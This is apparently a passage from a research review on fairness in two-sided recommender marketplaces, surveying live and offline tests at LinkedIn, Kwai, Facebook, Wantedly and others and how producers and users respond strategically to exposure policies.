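*A Framework for Fairness in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Basu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2020) describes a method developed at LinkedIn for sites where members both receive suggestions and appear in them. It extends Singh and Joachims's linear programme to many sessions, giving older sessions less weight. To save time, the system solves the programme only occasionally and uses the stored dual variables to rank new lists.

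Basu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated network of 1,000 members. Without re-ranking, one of two groups received 71% of the benefit from being recommended. Solving the programme directly lowered this to 54%, and the faster method that also tracked past sessions lowered it to 57%. The two groups still received suggestions of about equal quality, but this only compares the groups with each other, so suggestions could have got worse for both. The simulation also left out the framework's fairness constraint for the people receiving suggestions.

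*MS-Bridge* (Unger, Li and colleagues) combines several goals for each side of music and video platforms, such as how much a user listens and whether an artist wins new fans and keeps old ones. It balances the two sides with a form of Nash welfare, and its neural network passes information between its user and artist parts. On two datasets from Spotify and one each from Last.fm and Alibaba, the method improved on earlier models for every objective. In a simulation, most users and artists were better off, and the benefits grew over time.

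Unger and colleagues also analyze the economic value of the improvements and conclude that it is meaningful for listeners, artists and the platform. Because the improvements come from offline tests, this is a forecast, not a measurement of revenue.

Evidence from travel and retail has similar limits. Nguyen and colleagues' commission figures for Expedia came from logged searches. Seputis, who works at the second-hand marketplace Vinted, and colleagues also ran their tests offline. The live test at the online shop OTTO involved real customers, but it balanced clicks against orders rather than users' interests against producers'.

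### Live tests on social networks and job sites

A social network's connection suggestions can underrepresent members who rarely log in, because the model has less data about them. *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (2020) corrects for this by converting each score into a percentile within the member's own group. If a rarely active member scores higher than 80% of the rarely active members who received invitations, the new score is 0.80. A frequent member who does equally well among frequent members also gets 0.80. The method adjusts the percentiles for position bias.

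In a live test, rarely active members received 5.72% more invitations, and the number accepted rose by 4.85%. A stricter version, which also equalised scores among members who wouldn't have received an invitation, produced gains about half as large. Neither version had a statistically significant effect on frequent members, but a loss spread over a much larger group is hard to detect. If rarely active members originally received 10% of invitations, their whole gain could come from a 0.6% loss for everyone else.

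*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes a three-week test that LinkedIn ran in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of recruiters. The system re-ranked candidates so that the gender mix near the top of each list matched a target for that search. On average, the less well represented gender came very close to its target share of the top 100. This result shows who appeared in the lists, but not who got a message or a job.

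A more recent test measured whether people stay. On the job site Wantedly Visit, recruiters receive lists of candidates and can send them messages, so the recruiters are the users and the candidates are the producers. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, found that candidates with very few recent matches were much more likely to leave, while extra matches made little difference to those who already had several. They therefore gave a bonus to candidates who had received fewer than three recent messages:

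$$\text{new score} = \text{score} + \beta\,\gamma^{\,n}$$

Here *n* is the number of times the candidate already appears near the top of recruiters' lists. With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, for example, a candidate who appears ten times gets a bonus of 0.07 instead of 0.2. Candidates with little chance of a match get no bonus, since showing them would waste the recruiter's attention.

The test ran for four weeks in November and December 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. The odds that a candidate stopped logging in were 4.3% lower with the bonus, but not significantly so (*p* = 0.128). The data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 10% to an increase of about 1%. The 5.4% rise in matches wasn't significant either. There was no sign that more companies left the site, which would affect revenue, though the test could have missed a small effect.

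The test may also have understated the benefit. About 70% of the candidates shown to each group of recruiters were also shown to the other group, so most candidates experienced both policies. When Ute and colleagues looked only at candidates shown to only one group, the estimate was similar, but the sample was less than a third as large.

### Do producers respond to more exposure?

An ordinary A/B test measures effects on producers poorly because both groups of users see the same producers. If a new policy gives a singer more exposure in one group, the singer's reaction affects the music available to both. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) adds that producers take longer than users to react, and that splitting producers into separate groups means showing each one to only some of the users.

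Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creator-Side Recommender System*, accept that limit. They split users and creators on Kwai, a short-video app with over 100 million users, into groups, so that each group of users sees only videos from its own group of creators. Their system, DualRec, finds users for each video instead of videos for each user. When someone uploads a video, it looks for 200 users who are likely to respond in ways the creator can see, such as likes and comments. Watch time counts for less, because creators can't see it.

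Users matched with a video must open the app to see it. When users were chosen for suitability alone, only 49% opened the app the next day, and a few were matched with over 10,000 videos. Predicting who would visit raised the share to 82%, and a limit of ten matched videos per user spread the matches across more users. The matched videos then get a bonus in the ordinary ranking. DualRec controls about 2% of all exposure.

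*Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) reports another test, in which Facebook's News Feed showed the posts of a random 2% of producers to more of their followers. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) tested a method that aims to encourage creators to serve niche audiences. For comparison, *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a new model for Kuaishou, the company behind Kwai. The model learned only from users' feedback.

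| Test | Effect on users | Effect on producers |
|---|---|---|
| DualRec, first version, 7 days | No decline, according to the researchers | 11.7% more new videos reached 1,000 exposures |
| DualRec, final version, 21 days | No decline, according to the researchers | 2.9% more creators active each day |
| Facebook, 2% of producers | Not the focus of the test | 26% more likes, 9% more comments, 0.19% more posts |
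| Niche audiences, 3 weeks | Main benefit measure up 1.13% | 0.17% more popular creators active, 0.06% more of the others |
| OneRec-V2, 1 week | More time in the app | Views of new videos down 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in the Lite version |

DualRec's result is encouraging because the system it replaced already prioritized new videos with little exposure, much as FairRec does. The videos also later gained far more than the 200 viewers that DualRec found for them, so the early exposure helped the ordinary recommender discover them. But Chen and colleagues publish no figures for user satisfaction, and they don't say which videos lost exposure to the new ones.

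Facebook's producers reacted much less than Kwai's. In the Kwai tests, each 1% rise in the number of videos reaching 1,000 exposures went with a 0.13% rise in active creators. Facebook's producers got 26% more likes but posted only 0.19% more. The measures aren't the same, and professional creators with an established following may post on a regular schedule however many likes they get. The Facebook result could also overstate the effect of a wider policy, because a platform can give 2% of producers more exposure while taking little from the rest, but it can't give everyone a larger share.

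Judged by time spent alone, OneRec-V2 would have looked like a clear success. Its figures show why a live test should also measure outcomes for producers, even when the goal is to please users.

All of these tests were probably too short to show the full effect. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect follows an exponential curve, a one-week test captures about 15% of it and a three-week test about 38%. Some effects change direction. When Facebook began to send people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group. Effects on creators may take even longer to appear. In the niche-audience test, the change in active popular creators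 went from −0.2% in the first week to +0.24% in the second and +0.48% in the third.

### Producers who leave

*Multi-FR* (2021) argues for producer fairness partly on the grounds that producers who get too little exposure will leave. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) reviews mathematical models in which creators quit if they don't get enough exposure or engagement over a certain period.

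*Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (2024) proves that a platform that considers only users' immediate preferences can lose every user and creator, even when a forward-looking policy would have kept many of them. For example, suppose there are four users, who stay only if they get at least two recommendations, and five creators, who stay only if they reach at least two users. Every user likes creator A best, but each has a different second favourite among B, C, D and E.

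- If everyone gets their top two, B, C, D and E have one viewer each, so they leave. The platform can then recommend only A, and all the users leave too.
- If two users get A and B and the other two get A and C, then A, B, C and all four users stay. Only two users have to give up their second favourite.

Real producers don't seem to react this sharply. On Wantedly, candidates with few matches left more often, but this is a correlation, and they may have had few matches because they were already losing interest. When the platform gave such candidates more exposure, the effect on departures was too small to distinguish from chance. The Kwai test is better evidence that exposure affects whether creators stay active, though a rise of 2.9% is much smaller than the collapse the theorem allows.

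### Producers who copy their items

An exposure guarantee for every item rewards producers for listing more items. Di Nunzio, Fabris and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Incentives for Item Duplication under Fair Ranking Policies*, using five artificial items and a search repeated up to 100 times. In one version, the items have relevance 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. If exposure is proportional to relevance, the best item should get 1/2.5, or 40%, of the exposure. If its owner adds an identical copy, the two together should get 2/3.5, or 57%. Even if the copy has only half the relevance, the pair should get 50%.

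Copies also gain exposure when a platform sorts by relevance alone, since they fill another place in the list. But in every setting Di Nunzio and colleagues tried, copying an item gained more exposure under a policy that strongly favored fairness. The advantage shrank when the policy gave fairness less weight or when copies lost relevance. The experiment didn't measure how many sellers would act on this incentive.

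*Fair ranking* (2022) suggests that platforms base relevance partly on things that are hard to copy, such as a video's views or a product's reviews. This would weaken the incentive to add extra listings, but it would also favour items that have already had a lot of exposure, which is the problem the exposure guarantee was meant to solve. A platform could instead guarantee exposure to each producer, so that producers gain nothing from extra listings, but it would then have to stop sellers from opening several accounts.

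Guaranteed exposure can also encourage better work. In the model from *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025), newcomers have little reason to invest in quality if hardly anyone will see the result. A small guaranteed trial raises the return on effort, especially if newcomers who pass a quality test then get more exposure. Making the test harder without guaranteeing a trial often lowers it. Copies also benefit less from a short trial than from a permanent share of exposure.

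Randomised rankings may also change what producers make. In the 2022 model of creator incentives, creators choose their content to maximise their exposure, and more random exploration by the recommender pushes them towards content with broad appeal. A policy that spreads exposure among existing producers could therefore make the catalogue less varied over time.

### Users who look inflexible

Re-rankers that show less popular items to flexible users give people a reason to appear picky. In *Who Pays?*, Farastu, Mattei and Burke (2022) call users who do this "bossy", a term from the theory of voting and allocation.

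Suppose a producer guarantee lowers relevance by 12 points across four users, or 3 points each. One of them starts to play only jazz, so the re-ranker leaves that user's list unchanged and the other three lose 4 points each. The narrower profile also makes the jazz listener's recommendations worse, but if that loss is, say, 1 point, the user is still better off than when losing 3. If the re-ranker doesn't shift the loss to other users, producers get less exposure instead.

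A platform could require every list to include some of the guaranteed items, but users may learn to skip them. It could also limit how much any user can lose, as FairRec tries to do by limiting envy. Users could still make themselves look inflexible, but the limit would cap the burden on everyone else. Farastu and colleagues offer an argument and a simple model, but no evidence that users try to look inflexible. To do so, users would have to know how the re-ranker works and put up with worse recommendations in the meantime.

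*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users who rate items strategically to help content reach more people and finds that no user ends up worse off.

### What people count as fair

Few researchers have asked the people concerned before choosing a fairness measure. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, interviewed 40 people connected with a Danish recruitment agency whose software suggests candidates to its recruiters. They asked each person what fairness in hiring meant to them before offering their own definition, and then discussed hypothetical cases. The interviewees were ten recruiters, 16 other agency employees, nine job seekers and five company representatives, so almost two-thirds worked for the agency.

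Kaya and Bogers first ran a survey to find job seekers. Of the 246 people who answered, 30% said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work, 50% said they hadn't, and the rest didn't know. Age was by far the most common suspected reason, followed by gender. LinkedIn's re-ranker balances candidates by gender, so it could meet its target exactly and still give older candidates very little exposure. The survey can't establish how common age discrimination is, because it records what people suspected and the respondents had all agreed to be contacted by the agency. But it suggests which groups a hiring platform should check.

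Applicants also care about who makes the decision. Kaya and Bogers cite four studies by Lavanchy and colleagues in which people in the role of job applicants considered recruitment by algorithm less fair than recruitment by humans, whether or not the humans had an algorithm's help. Exposure and NDCG gaps don't measure this, so applicants might still object to the process even if a platform reduced both gaps to zero.

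*The Order of Recommendation Matters* cites earlier research on music artists' views, which found a need for recommenders that are transparent and less biased towards popular music. Measures such as the Gini index and exposure by popularity group address popularity bias but not transparency. Publishing an exposure floor that artists can check would help with transparency.

The Danish case also involves a third group. Recruiters receive the recommendations and job seekers are the producers, but the companies with vacancies depend on the recruiters' choices and never see the lists. A method with one loss for users and one for producers would not account for those companies' interests.
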